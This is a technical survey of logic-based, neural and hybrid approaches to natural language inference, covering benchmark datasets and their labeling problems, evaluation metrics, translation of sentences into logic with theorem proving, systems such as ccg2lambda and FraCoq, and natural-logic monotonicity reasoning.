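# Logic-based, neural and hybrid approaches to natural language inference

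## The inference task, its test sets and the terms used to compare systems

In natural language inference (NLI), a system takes one text, the premise, as true and decides whether a second text, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in a survey of test sets for language understanding, trace the task to work at Stanford University in 1973. Researchers like NLI as a test because it isolates meaning. According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), a system needs to extract the meanings of two sentences and do little else.

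Natural language inference systems fall into three families. A symbolic (or logic-based) system applies explicit rules to structured representations of the sentences. A neural model is a network that learns its behaviour from data and has no explicit inference rules. In a hybrid system, symbolic and neural components both contribute to the answer.

Take a premise from the dissertation *Symbolic and Neural Approaches to Natural Language Inference* (2021): "Two dogs are chasing a cat."

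- "Some animals are moving" follows from it. The label is **entailment**.
- "Every animal is sleeping" cannot be true at the same time. The label is **contradiction**.
- "Two dogs are chasing a black cat" may or may not be true. The label is **neutral**.

Reversing the last pair, so that the black cat is in the premise, changes the label to entailment, because a black cat is a cat. Contradiction does not depend on order, because if A rules out B, then B rules out A.

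### Strict entailment and what a person would infer

In formal semantics, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true, and the two contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, consider this too strict for practical use, because nobody can check all possible worlds. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini had proposed a looser definition in 2005 for the first Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge. Under their definition, the premise entails hypothesis h if, typically, a human reader "would infer that h is most likely true", given an ordinary command of the language and common background knowledge.

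The two definitions give different answers on ordinary sentences. Strictly, "The woman is cutting a tomato" does not entail "The woman is slicing a tomato", since she might be cutting it into squares, but most people would accept the inference. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch responded to the 2005 definition by demanding that test makers specify which world knowledge counts. Christopher Manning argued in 2006 for the opposite approach, using untrained annotators without guidelines, and the makers of the large data sets have mostly taken his approach.

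FraCaS and the logic-style sets (FOLIO, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA, ProverQA) use strict entailment, while the RTE challenges, SICK, SNLI and MultiNLI use the judgement of ordinary readers. A logic-based system can therefore lose points on the second group for an answer that a logician would defend.

### Sets of sentence pairs

FraCaS (Framework for Computational Semantics) is the oldest of the test sets. Robin Cooper and colleagues published it in 1996 as a set of 346 problems, each with one to five premises and a question whose answer is "yes", "no" or "don't know". The problems cover the standard topics of formal semantics, such as quantifiers, ellipsis, comparatives and verbs of belief. Bill MacCartney and Manning later turned the questions into statements, which made the set usable for automatic systems. It is very small, and AL Jallad and colleagues caution against generalizing from results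 on it.

The RTE challenges ran from 2005 to 2011, with fewer than a thousand examples each. The first three had only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and contradiction became a separate label in 2008. Some later sets returned to two labels, including HANS, which tests whether neural models rely on shortcuts, and MED, which tests how well they handle monotonicity.

Marco Marelli and colleagues released SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) in 2014. They took picture captions, removed difficult material such as modal verbs and proper names, and used rules to derive three variants of each sentence, for instance by adding a negation or switching between active and passive. Five crowdworkers labelled each of the 9,927 sentence pairs, and the majority label became the final one. The workers saw one short example per label but received no further guidelines and were not told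 where the sentences came from.

SNLI, the Stanford corpus that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, is far larger, at 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses. Each worker read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. If at least three of the five votes agreed, that label became the gold label, the answer against which researchers score systems. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and about 2% ended up with no gold label. Workers agreed least on the neutral label.

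Williams and colleagues collected MultiNLI's 433,000 pairs in much the same way as SNLI. The premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so models are also tested on genres they were not trained on. The workers were unanimous on 58.2% of the pairs they relabelled, almost the same as for SNLI.

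### First-order notation and the logic-style sets

Many symbolic systems work on formulas, and so do the people who build logic-style test sets. The usual formal language is first-order logic, which has predicates, connectives and quantifiers. The premise about the dogs comes out as

∃x ∃y ∃z (Dog(x) ∧ Dog(y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ Cat(z) ∧ Chase(x, z) ∧ Chase(y, z))

where ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". In words: there are two different dogs and a cat, and each of the dogs is chasing the cat. The other symbols are ∀ ("for every"), → ("if … then"), ∨ ("or") and ¬ ("not").

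A theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a conclusion from given formulas, cannot derive "Some animals are moving", or ∃x (Animal(x) ∧ Move(x)), from the premise alone. It also needs ∀x (Dog(x) → Animal(x)) and ∀x ∀y (Chase(x, y) → Move(x)). Readers already know both facts, but the prover has them only if someone supplies them. Chen, Gao and Moss (*NeuralLog*, 2021) name missing background knowledge as one of the two main weaknesses of logic-based systems, along with sentences that express the same content in a different syntactic form.

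The logic-style sets avoid most of this problem by putting what the proof needs into the premises. For FOLIO, Han and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers write 487 sets of premises and 1,430 conclusions, with a formula for every sentence. They then ran an inference engine on the formulas to check the labels. One story lists six types of wild turkey and rules out five for a wild turkey named Tom. This makes "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" True and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" False, while "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because no premise mentions Joey.

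Unknown (called "Uncertain" in ProverQA) corresponds to neutral, meaning that neither the conclusion nor its negation follows. The label depends on the open-world assumption, under which missing information leaves a question open. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever does not follow from the premises counts as false, so Joey would not be a turkey. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) lists the synthetic set RuleTaker as closed-world. *ProofWriter* (2020) builds on the RuleTaker data (machine-generated English facts and rules with proofs attached) and allows both conventions. Scores under the two conventions are not comparable, because the closed-world version has no Unknown label.

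PrOntoQA is also synthetic. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated each example from an invented world described in first-order logic. This let them translate a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, back into a formal proof and check every step. However, the questions need only repeated modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

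ProverQA has 1,500 problems and a wider range of rules. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, built each problem backwards from its goal. They fixed the goal's truth value, sampled a rule leading to it, used the prover Prover9 to compute the truth values the rule's other parts must have, and repeated this for those parts. They then added distracting facts and used a language model to put everything into English. Easy problems take one or two steps, medium ones three to five, and hard ones six to nine.

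A dataset's labels can be wrong even when its examples are paired with logical formulas. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that 17 labels in FOLIO's validation set (about 8.4%) were inconsistent with the accompanying formulas.

### Unclear reference and the labels in SICK

SICK has a deeper problem. Chen and colleagues came across these two pairs while going through their system's errors:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
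|---|---|---|
| A man is folding a tortilla | A man is unfolding a tortilla | Neutral |
| A man is playing a guitar | A man is not playing a guitar | Contradiction |

Both pairs are contradictions if the two sentences in each pair describe the same man at the same moment, and both are neutral if "a man" can refer to a different man each time. The pairs have different labels in SICK, which no single rule about reference can produce.

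*Correcting Contradictions*, by Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, reports 611 SICK pairs labeled as contradictions in one direction only, which is logically impossible. The paper attributes this to the indefinite article. Captions introduce people and things with "a", and the annotators weren't told whether to assume that the two sentences in a pair referred to the same ones. The researchers' remedy was to assume the same event and entities regardless of the articles, as long as each sentence has a single predicate and the two are close in meaning. They call this a hard compromise. The alternative was to mark nearly all these pairs neutral, in a corpus where more than half the pairs were already neutral.

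Any fixed rule about whether a premise and hypothesis describe the same event causes problems. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic, which is a contradiction only if there was one boat. But if annotators always assume a single event, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". SNLI reduces this problem by tying both sentences to one photo. According to *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025), most NLI datasets now assume that the premise and hypothesis refer to the same things.

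Kalouli and colleagues eventually went through all of SICK. They ran four symbolic systems over it, one in two configurations, and kept a label where enough of the systems agreed with each other and with the original annotators. They labelled the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, once by strict logic and once by common sense. Under strict logic, 1,064 pairs changed label, including 699 from neutral to contradiction and 241 from entailment to neutral. The number of contradictions rose from 1,465 to 2,148. The team also set aside 112 pairs as ungrammatical or absurd. The logical and common-sense labels differ for 307 pairs.

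These corrections affect any comparison of logic-based and neural systems. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested MonaLog, a symbolic system that edits the words of the premise directly, on an earlier and partial correction of SICK. MonaLog's accuracy rose from 77.2% on the old labels to 81.7% on the new ones, while that of BERT, a widely used neural language model, fell from 86.7% to 85.0%. The corrections closed about two thirds of the gap between them. This result calls for some caution, because MonaLog's developers helped decide the corrections and tuned the system to them. Even experts disagreed about the labels, and Hu's team independently gave the same label to only 246 of the 409 changes that Kalouli's team had proposed. The full re-annotation probably also favours symbolic systems slightly, because the new guidelines assume shared reference wherever possible, as those systems always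 do.

### Precision and recall

A logic-based system typically answers "entailment" or "contradiction" only when it has found a proof, and "neutral" otherwise. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not distinguish wrong entailment and contradiction answers from missed ones, so researchers also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's entailment and contradiction answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true entailments and contradictions that it finds.

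Suppose that a test has 100 pairs, 30 of them entailments, 15 contradictions and 55 neutral. A prover finds 27 proofs. In 26 cases the gold label agrees, and in one the gold label is neutral. It answers "neutral" to the other 73 pairs and is right about 54 of them. Then:

- precision is 26/27, or about 96%
- recall is 26/45, or about 58%
- accuracy is (26 + 54)/100, or 80%.

The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answers "neutral" would score 55% here. On the real SICK test set, with the original labels, the same program would score 56.4%.

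The invented prover resembles a real one, Lasha Abzianidze's LangPro. Chen and colleagues list LangPro at 98.0% precision, 58.1% recall and 81.4% accuracy on SICK, and BERT at 86.8%, 85.4% and 86.7%. LangPro misses about two in five of the inferences, far more than BERT, but its positive verdicts are seldom wrong and more reliable than BERT's. Papers also compute these figures differently. MonaLog's published 83.8% precision on SICK is not comparable with LangPro's 98.0% because it is an average over all three labels, including the unreliable "neutral".

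Precision and recall measure a system's performance on sentences, while soundness and completeness describe its underlying logic. A sound prover proves only what follows from its formulas, and a complete one can prove everything that follows. Even with a sound prover, precision can be imperfect if a formula mistranslates its sentence or the gold label is wrong. Recall can be poor with a complete prover that lacks a rule it needs, such as the rule that dogs are animals.

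### Compositionality and systematicity

Compositionality is the principle that a sentence's meaning is determined by its parts and how they are combined, and inference depends on both. *Hy-NLI* (Kalouli, Crouch and de Paiva, 2020) treats "The turtle is following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle" as a contradiction, although they contain the same words. But "The boy met the girl" entails "The girl met the boy". Both pairs swap subject and object, but their labels differ because meeting is mutual and following is not.

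Systematicity is the ability to handle every well-formed recombination of parts and structures already mastered. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used it in 1988 to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates their argument. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbolic system explains this by default because it represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), a relation with three terms in fixed places, and any system that can build that formula can build I(b, c, a) from the same pieces. The inference to "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", ∃x I(x, b, c), works for any names because it depends only on the formula's form. A network need not represent "Ann" or "introduced" as separate pieces, so its grasp of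 one sentence does not guarantee its grasp of the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in a network's architecture explains why it must behave systematically, even if it can be made to do so. Whether later networks meet this challenge is still in dispute, and a test set can measure only how a network behaves, not whether its architecture explains that behaviour.

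## Translating sentences into logic and proving the conclusion

A symbolic system that reasons with formulas first has to get them out of ordinary sentences. Most systems of this kind follow the same five steps:

1. A parser works out the grammatical structure of the premise and the hypothesis.
2. Each word gets a meaning template, which is a piece of a formula with gaps in it.
3. The system fills the gaps in the order that the grammar dictates, until it has one formula per sentence.
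4. It adds background facts as further formulas, or axioms.
5. A theorem prover searches for a proof of the hypothesis. A proof means entailment. If there is none, the prover tries the negation of the hypothesis, and a proof of that means contradiction. If both searches fail, the answer is neutral.

The pipeline fails when the parser gets the structure wrong, when no template fits a construction, or when the prover lacks a fact about words or the world. Missing facts cause the most failures on ordinary text. On FraCaS, which requires few outside facts, wrong parses and missing templates matter more.

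### From a sentence to a formula

Many of these systems parse with combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), a theory of syntax by Mark Steedman. CCG gives every word a category that records what the word must combine with. The basic categories include N (noun), NP (noun phrase) and S (sentence). A word of category X/Y combines with a Y on its right to form an X, and a word of category X\Y does the same with a Y on its left. "Some" is NP/N, because it turns a noun on its right into a noun phrase. A transitive verb is (S\NP)/NP, because it takes its object from the right and then its subject from the left to form a sentence.

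The grammar suits logic because each grammatical step has a matching step in the meaning. Meanings are functions, written with the symbol λ. For example, λx.woman(x) is a function that returns woman(ann) when applied to Ann. When two phrases combine, one meaning becomes the input of the other. Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues (2016), in *ccg2lambda*, present an open-source system that builds formulas this way, and they use "Some woman ordered tea" as an example:

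| Phrase | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| some | NP/N | λF.λG.∃x (F(x) ∧ G(x)) |
| woman | N | λx.woman(x) |
| some woman | NP | λG.∃x (woman(x) ∧ G(x)) |
| tea | NP | λF.∃y (tea(y) ∧ F(y)) |
| ordered | (S\NP)/NP | λQ₁.λQ₂.Q₂(λx.Q₁(λy.order(x, y))) |
| ordered tea | S\NP | λQ₂.Q₂(λx.∃y (tea(y) ∧ order(x, y))) |
| some woman ordered tea | S | ∃x (woman(x) ∧ ∃y (tea(y) ∧ order(x, y))) |

"Some" takes two properties, F and G, and returns the claim that something has both. "Woman" fills F, and the rest of the sentence fills G. "Tea" is a plain noun that a special rule turns into a noun phrase meaning "some tea". The verb has gaps for its object (Q₁) and subject (Q₂). Once both are filled, no λs remain and the result is an ordinary first-order formula.

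A single template, λE.λx.E(x), covers every noun. The system replaces E with the noun's dictionary form, such as "woman" or "tea". Only words with a logical function, such as "every", "not" and "or", need their own entries. An early version of the system had 57 general templates and 80 entries for such words. A linguist writes the templates and entries by hand, and the system needs no training data.

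### From formulas to a label

The same system accepts several premises, as in this problem:

- Premise 1: All women ordered coffee or tea.
 ∀x (woman(x) → ∃y ((tea(y) ∨ coffee(y)) ∧ order(x, y)))
- Premise 2: Some woman did not order coffee.
 ∃x (woman(x) ∧ ¬∃y (coffee(y) ∧ order(x, y)))
- Hypothesis: Some woman ordered tea.
 ∃x (woman(x) ∧ ∃y (tea(y) ∧ order(x, y)))

By premise 2, some woman *a* ordered no coffee. Premise 1 holds for every woman, so *a* ordered something, *b*, that is tea or coffee. Since *a* ordered no coffee, *b* must be tea. So *a* is a woman who ordered tea, which proves the hypothesis, and the label is entailment.

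Changing the problem slightly gives the other two labels. If the hypothesis is "No woman ordered tea", the prover finds no proof of it but proves its negation, so the label is contradiction. Without premise 2, every woman may have ordered coffee, or one may have ordered tea. Neither the original hypothesis nor its negation is then provable, so the label is neutral.

A neutral answer is less certain than the other two, because a failed search does not show that no proof exists. No program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it has a proof. Developers therefore set a time limit, and the system answers "neutral" when it runs out. Bos and Markert (2005), in *Recognising Textual Entailment with Logical Inference*, reduced the uncertainty by running a model builder alongside the prover. A model builder searches for a situation in which a formula is true. If it finds one in which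 the premise is true and the hypothesis false, the hypothesis cannot be proved from the premise and the prover can stop. For the problem without premise 2, a situation with one woman, one cup of coffee and no tea is enough.

### Missing facts in the first RTE challenge

Bos and Markert tried their system on the test set of the first RTE challenge, which has 800 pairs of mostly news-like text, half of them entailments. They parsed the sentences with CCG, translated them into first-order logic, and gave the formulas to the prover Vampire and the model builder Paradox.

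Their background axioms came from three sources. They wrote about 20 general ones by hand, such as the rule that if an event happens in a place, whoever carries it out is there too. Geographical facts came from the CIA's factbook of countries. The rest came automatically from WordNet, a large database of English words and the relations between them. If WordNet listed A as a kind of B, the system added ∀x (A(x) → B(x)). With ∀x (soar(x) → rise(x)), the prover could infer "Crude oil prices rise" from "Crude oil prices soared to record levels".

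The prover found only 30 proofs in the test set. Of these, 23 matched the official label, for a precision of 76.7% and a recall of 5.8%. Accuracy was 52%, against 50% for always giving the same answer. Bos and Markert attribute most of the missing proofs to a lack of lexical and background knowledge. In one pair, the premise is that four firefighters died when their vehicle drifted onto the shoulder of a highway and hit a parked truck, and the hypothesis is that four firefighters were killed in a car accident. Neither WordNet nor the handwritten axioms supplied the fact needed to connect the two.

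To make up for missing facts, Bos and Markert used the model builder for a looser test. They built the smallest possible situation for the premise alone and another for the premise and hypothesis together, then compared their sizes. If the hypothesis adds little, it probably follows from the premise. For the firefighters, the first situation contained 11 entities and the second 12, and the system now correctly answered "entailment". With features of this kind, recall rose to 73.5%, but accuracy rose only to 56.2%. A simple measure of word overlap, combined with sentence lengths, was about as accurate, at 56.9%.

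Combining everything gave 57.7%, and 61.2% once the system also knew which of seven sources a pair came from. Other entrants in the challenge scored between 50% and 59%, so this was a good result for its time. But most of the extra recall came from a statistical guess based on the size of a model, which lacks the guarantee that a proof provides.

### Adding a fact only when a proof stalls

*On-demand Injection of Lexical Knowledge for Recognising Textual Entailment* (Martínez-Gómez, Mineshima and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding every relevant WordNet fact before the proof starts can create a contradiction. Take the premise "A black and white dog naps" and the hypothesis "A black and white dog sleeps". WordNet lists "black" and "white" as opposites, so a system that adds all the facts in advance includes ∀x (black(x) → ¬white(x)). The premise contradicts this axiom, and in standard logic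 everything follows from a contradiction, including both the hypothesis and its negation.

Their version of ccg2lambda waits until the prover gets stuck. It represents the premise as

∃x ∃v (dog(x) ∧ white(x) ∧ black(x) ∧ nap(v) ∧ Subj(v) = x)

where v is an event of napping whose subject is the dog. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The system breaks the premise into a pool of separate facts: dog(x), white(x), black(x), nap(v) and Subj(v) = x.
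2. It breaks the hypothesis into goals in the same way. They are identical except that sleep(v) replaces nap(v).
3. The prover matches the goals against the pool. It settles all of them except sleep(v).
4. The system looks for facts in the pool that concern the same thing as the stuck goal, here the event v, and finds nap(v).
5. It checks WordNet for a relation between "nap" and "sleep". WordNet has one, so the system adds ∀v (nap(v) → sleep(v)) and restarts the proof, which now succeeds.

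The system never compares "black" with "white", because it can prove both of those goals without an added axiom. If it cannot prove a goal, and WordNet lists that goal and a matching fact as opposites, it adds an axiom of the form "if A then not B", which can lead to a contradiction label.

Treating verbs as events simplifies the axioms that link them. If a transitive verb is written as chase(x, y) and an intransitive one as move(x), an axiom linking them must specify which participant moves. With events, ∀v (chase(v) → move(v)) is enough. An adverb becomes one more condition on the event, which the prover can drop to derive "John greets Mary" from "John greets Mary warmly".

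On SICK, this method raised recall from 46.5% to 62.1% and lowered precision only from 98.9% to 97.1%, whereas adding all the axioms at the start lowered it to 93.0%. The method called the prover about 11 times per problem instead of 4, but each call took about 10 milliseconds.

One sense of "wear" in WordNet is damage from long use, so the system wrongly concluded from a biker wearing black gear that a biker wearing black was breaking the gears. Such mistakes were rare. More often, the system lacked a relation it needed, so it could not infer strumming a guitar from playing one, or a field from tall green grass. "Play" and "strum" are sister terms in WordNet, meaning two kinds of the same thing. Some sister terms entail each other, but many, such as "stand" and "run", do not, so a rule that treated all sister terms as entailing each other would produce false proofs.

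### Meanings that first-order logic cannot express

FraCaS problems require little knowledge of the world but contain many constructions that are hard to translate into logic. The word "most" is a classic example. No first-order formula built from student(x) and work(x) expresses "Most students work". Higher-order logic can express it as most(λx.student(x), λx.work(x)), a relation between two properties, because its predicates can apply to other predicates. Many computational linguists thought inference in higher-order logic was too slow to be practical.

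Mineshima, Martínez-Gómez and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-order logical inference with compositional semantics*, challenged this view with the system that became ccg2lambda. They used Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs people build step by step. They ran it without human help by giving it ready-made search procedures. They did not define "most" but gave Coq a few axioms about it. One allows the second property to become more general:

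∀F ∀G ∀H (most(F, G) → (∀x (G(x) → H(x)) → most(F, H)))

If most students work, and everyone who works is tired, then most students are tired. No matching axiom covers the first property, which in this example is being a student. The system therefore cannot prove from "Most Europeans can travel freely within Europe" that most Europeans who live outside Europe can do so, and the neutral answer is correct.

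Other axioms deal with verbs and adjectives that take a whole proposition. "Some student managed to come" entails that some student came, so the system has the axiom ∀x ∀P (manage(x, P) → P). The axiom for "fail" ends in ¬P instead. "Might" has no axiom, so nothing follows from "Some student might come" about whether one came.

On the six FraCaS sections that do not depend on resolving pronouns, ellipsis or time, the higher-order system got 69% of 181 problems right. Without the higher-order rules it got 59%. Nutcracker, a first-order system from Bos's line of work, got 50% on the same problems and exceeded its 30-second limit on 57 of them. The higher-order system never timed out, and its inference took 3.7 seconds per problem on average, against 11.2 for Nutcracker.

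### The Coq systems of Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis

FraCoq is another system that uses Coq, and its developers gradually extended it to cover all of FraCaS. *A Type-Theoretical system for the FraCaS test suite* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2017) describes a version in which each construction in a grammar called Grammatical Framework has a matching function in Coq. The version in *A Wide-Coverage Symbolic Natural Language Inference System* (2019) also handles pronouns and ellipsis, by recording what the text has mentioned and looking up missing material there. Given "Bill spoke to everyone that John did" and "John spoke to Mary", it finds that the missing verb is "spoke to" and can prove that Bill spoke to Mary.

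FraCoq also uses the record to handle comparatives. It translates "ITEL won more orders than APCOM lost" into two statements, that APCOM lost some number θ of orders and that ITEL won at least θ + 1.

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2021), in *Applied Temporal Analysis*, then took on the section about time, which no earlier system had attempted in full. They gave each verb a start time and an end time, and added a rule that an action with the same participants happens only once. This handles the following pair of problems:

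- "Smith wrote a novel in 1991" and "Smith wrote it in 1992" contradict each other. "It" is the same novel, so the rule makes the two periods of writing identical, but 1991 and 1992 do not overlap.
- "Smith wrote a novel in 1991" and "Smith wrote a novel in 1992" are neutral. The second novel may be a different one, so the rule does not apply.

The rule is not logically valid, since Jones can leave the office twice in a day. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis apply it everywhere because no FraCaS problem contradicts it.

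The table gives accuracy on each section as a percentage. A small number in brackets shows how many problems the system attempted, where that was well below the section's total. The "Size" column leaves out nine of the suite's 346 problems. The ccg2lambda column gives results for the 2015 system of Mineshima and colleagues. LangPro, the high-precision prover from the SICK comparison, works on a form closer to the original sentence.

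| Section | Size | Nutcracker | ccg2lambda | LangPro | FraCoq 2017 | FraCoq 2019 | FraCoq 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 75 | 53 | 77 | 93 (44) | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| Plurals | 33 | 52 | 67 | 73 (24) | 76 | 82 | 79 |
| Anaphora (pronouns) | 28 | – | – | – | – | 86 | 79 |
| Ellipsis | 52 | – | – | – | – | 87 | 81 |
| Adjectives | 22 | 32 | 68 | 73 (12) | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Comparatives | 31 | 45 | 48 | – | 56 | 87 | 65 |
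| Time | 75 | – | – | – | – | – | 73 |
| Verbs | 8 | 62 | 62 | – | – | 75 | 75 |
| Attitudes | 13 | 46 | 77 | 92 (9) | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| **All attempted** | 337 | 50 | 69 | 85 | 83 | 89 | 81 |
| **Problems attempted** | | 181 | 181 | 89 | 174 | 259 | 329 |

The 2021 version of FraCoq has the widest coverage but does worse than its predecessor on six of the eight sections they share. The largest drop was on comparatives, from 87% to 65%. For example, given that ITEL won more orders than APCOM did and that APCOM won ten, FraCoq failed to infer that ITEL won at least eleven. It fixes the time of the winning before it fills in the missing verb, although each company needs its own time. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis describe this as a common problem for logical approaches, where an analysis that works for one phenomenon is hard to combine with analyses of others.

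FraCoq's lead over ccg2lambda is also smaller than it looks. FraCoq does no parsing and starts from correct syntax trees that Ljunglöf and Siverbo prepared for FraCaS, while ccg2lambda starts from the raw sentences. People also helped build FraCoq's proofs. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis argue that search procedures for these particular proofs would be easy to write but would be weak evidence about new problems. They also point out that FraCaS has no separate test set, so a program with a table of the right answers would score 100%. For the 2019 run they changed six labels they considered wrong, and they counted a problem as entailment if the conclusion followed on any one reading. The FraCaS scores are best taken as a measure of how much of English semantics each system's logic can express, and are a much weaker guide to how often a system would be right on unfamiliar text.

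### Wrong parses and missing templates

Mineshima and colleagues trace most of their FraCaS errors to the parser, which could not handle multiword expressions such as "a lot of". Some parses were usable but awkward. In "Every student who works comes", the meaning needs "student who works" as a unit, so that "every" ranges over working students. The parser instead attaches "who works" to the finished phrase "every student". The team's fix was to give "every" an additional gap, which a later clause can fill:

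λF.λG.λH.∀x (F(x) ∧ G(x) → H(x))

F is the noun, G is the late restriction and H is the verb phrase. If there is no late restriction, G is true of everything.

A bad parse usually leads to a failed proof and so to a prediction of "neutral", which lowers recall but leaves precision almost unchanged. Martínez-Gómez et al. (2017) ran two parsers and accepted a proof from either one, unless the two gave opposite answers. They still considered their method unsuitable for longer texts, because parsing errors accumulate with sentence length.

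The ccg2lambda templates do not cover every category that its parsers produce. FraCoq's semantics only partly handled sentences in which several people or things act as a group or must be counted exactly, and these sentences accounted for 18 of its 28 errors in 2019. In both cases, the system tends to miss a proof.

A template that gives the wrong meaning can do more harm, because the prover will then find a valid proof from a wrong translation. FraCoq takes "the inhabitants of Cambridge" to mean all of them, so from "The inhabitants of Cambridge voted for a Labour MP" it proves that every inhabitant did. The FraCaS answer is "don't know".

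### A recent case: Japanese comparatives

Researchers still build systems of this kind for constructions that are hard to get right. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives*, present ccg-jcomp, which follows the English system of Haruta et al. (2022) and uses ccg2lambda to build its formulas. It treats an adjective as a relation between a thing and a degree: heavy(taro, d) means that Taro weighs at least d. "Taro is heavier than Jiro" then becomes

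∃d (heavy(taro, d) ∧ ¬heavy(jiro, d))

In words, there is a degree of weight that Taro reaches and Jiro does not. The system has an axiom that if one person reaches a degree that another does not, the first reaches every degree the second does. If Jiro is heavier than 70 kg, he reaches some degree above 70. By the axiom, Taro reaches it too, so Taro is also heavier than 70 kg.

This approach needs some changes for Japanese. Japanese adjectives have no ending like "-er", so "omoi" means "heavy" in one sentence and "heavier" in another. When a sentence has no comparative expression, the system inserts a silent element into the parse that compares the subject with a general standard of heaviness. Some expressions also carry a presupposition, which is background information that still holds when the sentence is negated. "Taro-wa Hanako izyoo-ni hayaoki-da" ("Taro is an earlier riser than Hanako")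 implies that Hanako is also an early riser, but the English translation does not. The system stores the presupposition separately from the main claim so that negation affects only the claim.

Mikami and colleagues tested the system on 71 comparative problems from JSeM, a Japanese counterpart of FraCaS, and compared it with three language models that saw no examples beforehand:

| System | Accuracy |
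|---|---|
| ccg-jcomp | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| Swallow 70B | 71.2% |
| Always "entailment" | 59.2% |
| Swallow 8B | 54.9% |

GPT-4o rarely solved the problems about presuppositions. It also inferred from "PC-6082 is faster than ITEL-XZ" that PC-6082 is fast, which does not follow, because both computers could be slow. Each model's score is an average over six prompts that list the three possible answers in different orders. Swallow 8B's score ranged from 22.5% to 64.7% depending on the order, which would not affect a prover.

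The lead over GPT-4o is about five problems out of 71, and the test dates from May 2025. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the logical system may no longer be ahead. The system's coverage is also narrow. The researchers removed problems that involve tense and replaced modal verbs with negation. They also wrote 58 new dictionary entries and a script of 60 entries to repair the parser's output.

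Even so, the system failed on "This stick is more bent than that one". The Japanese word for "bent" is a form of a verb, so the system gave it a verb's meaning, which did not fit the comparative template. GPT-4o got this problem right.

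## Natural logic: inference by editing the sentence itself

Natural logic applies inference rules directly to the words and phrases of a sentence, without translating it into formulas. The rules determine whether a small edit, such as replacing "firm" with "company", keeps the sentence true. A prover that works on formulas needs a translation of every word in both the premise and the hypothesis, including words that don't affect the answer.

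MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, argue for this approach with a premise that begins "Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected" and the hypothesis "Every big company in the poll reported cost increases". The phrase "more than expected" would be hard to write as a formula, but the inference doesn't require one because deleting the phrase cannot make a true sentence false. If "every" becomes "some" in both sentences, they share as many words as before, but the inference fails because the firm whose costs grew may be a small one. A system can therefore handle this example without a full translation into logic, but it must treat "every" and "some" differently.

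### Upward and downward positions

"Every linguist swims" is true if the set of linguists lies inside the set of swimmers. It stays true if the first set shrinks or the second grows, so "Every semanticist swims" and "Every linguist moves" both follow. The opposite changes can make it false, so "Every academic swims" and "Every linguist swims butterfly" do not follow.

A position is upward if a more general word can replace the one there without making a true sentence false, and downward if a more specific word can. "Every" is downward on its noun and upward on its verb phrase. "Some" is upward on both, "no" is downward on both, and "not" is downward on whatever it negates. "Most" is upward on its verb phrase, but its noun allows neither change. Adding a modifier makes a phrase more specific, so "All schoolgirls are on the train" entails "All happy schoolgirls are on the train".

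A word can be inside several such phrases at once, so a program works out its position from the parse tree. It begins with the whole sentence, which is upward, and moves down the tree, reversing the mark each time it passes a downward slot. Take "Nobody can enter without pants":

1. "Nobody" reverses the mark on everything it applies to, so "can enter without pants" is downward.
2. "Can" changes nothing, so "enter" and "without pants" are downward too.
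3. "Without" reverses the mark again, so "pants" is upward.

"Pants" can therefore become "clothes", and "Nobody can enter without clothes" follows. "Enter" is downward, so "Nobody can enter on foot without pants" also follows. A position is upward if the number of reversals is even and downward if it is odd. Polarity marks (↑ and ↓) show these directions, as in "every↑ linguist↓ swims↑".

The quantifier also has a mark, which is upward here, so a weaker quantifier can replace it. Hu and colleagues order the common quantifiers by hand, from "every" through "most", "many" and "several" down to "some". Replacing "every" with "some" is valid only if there are some linguists. First-order logic does not allow the step, since ∀x (linguist(x) → swim(x)) is true even if there are no linguists. Natural logic systems usually allow it, because people seldom talk about every member of an empty group.

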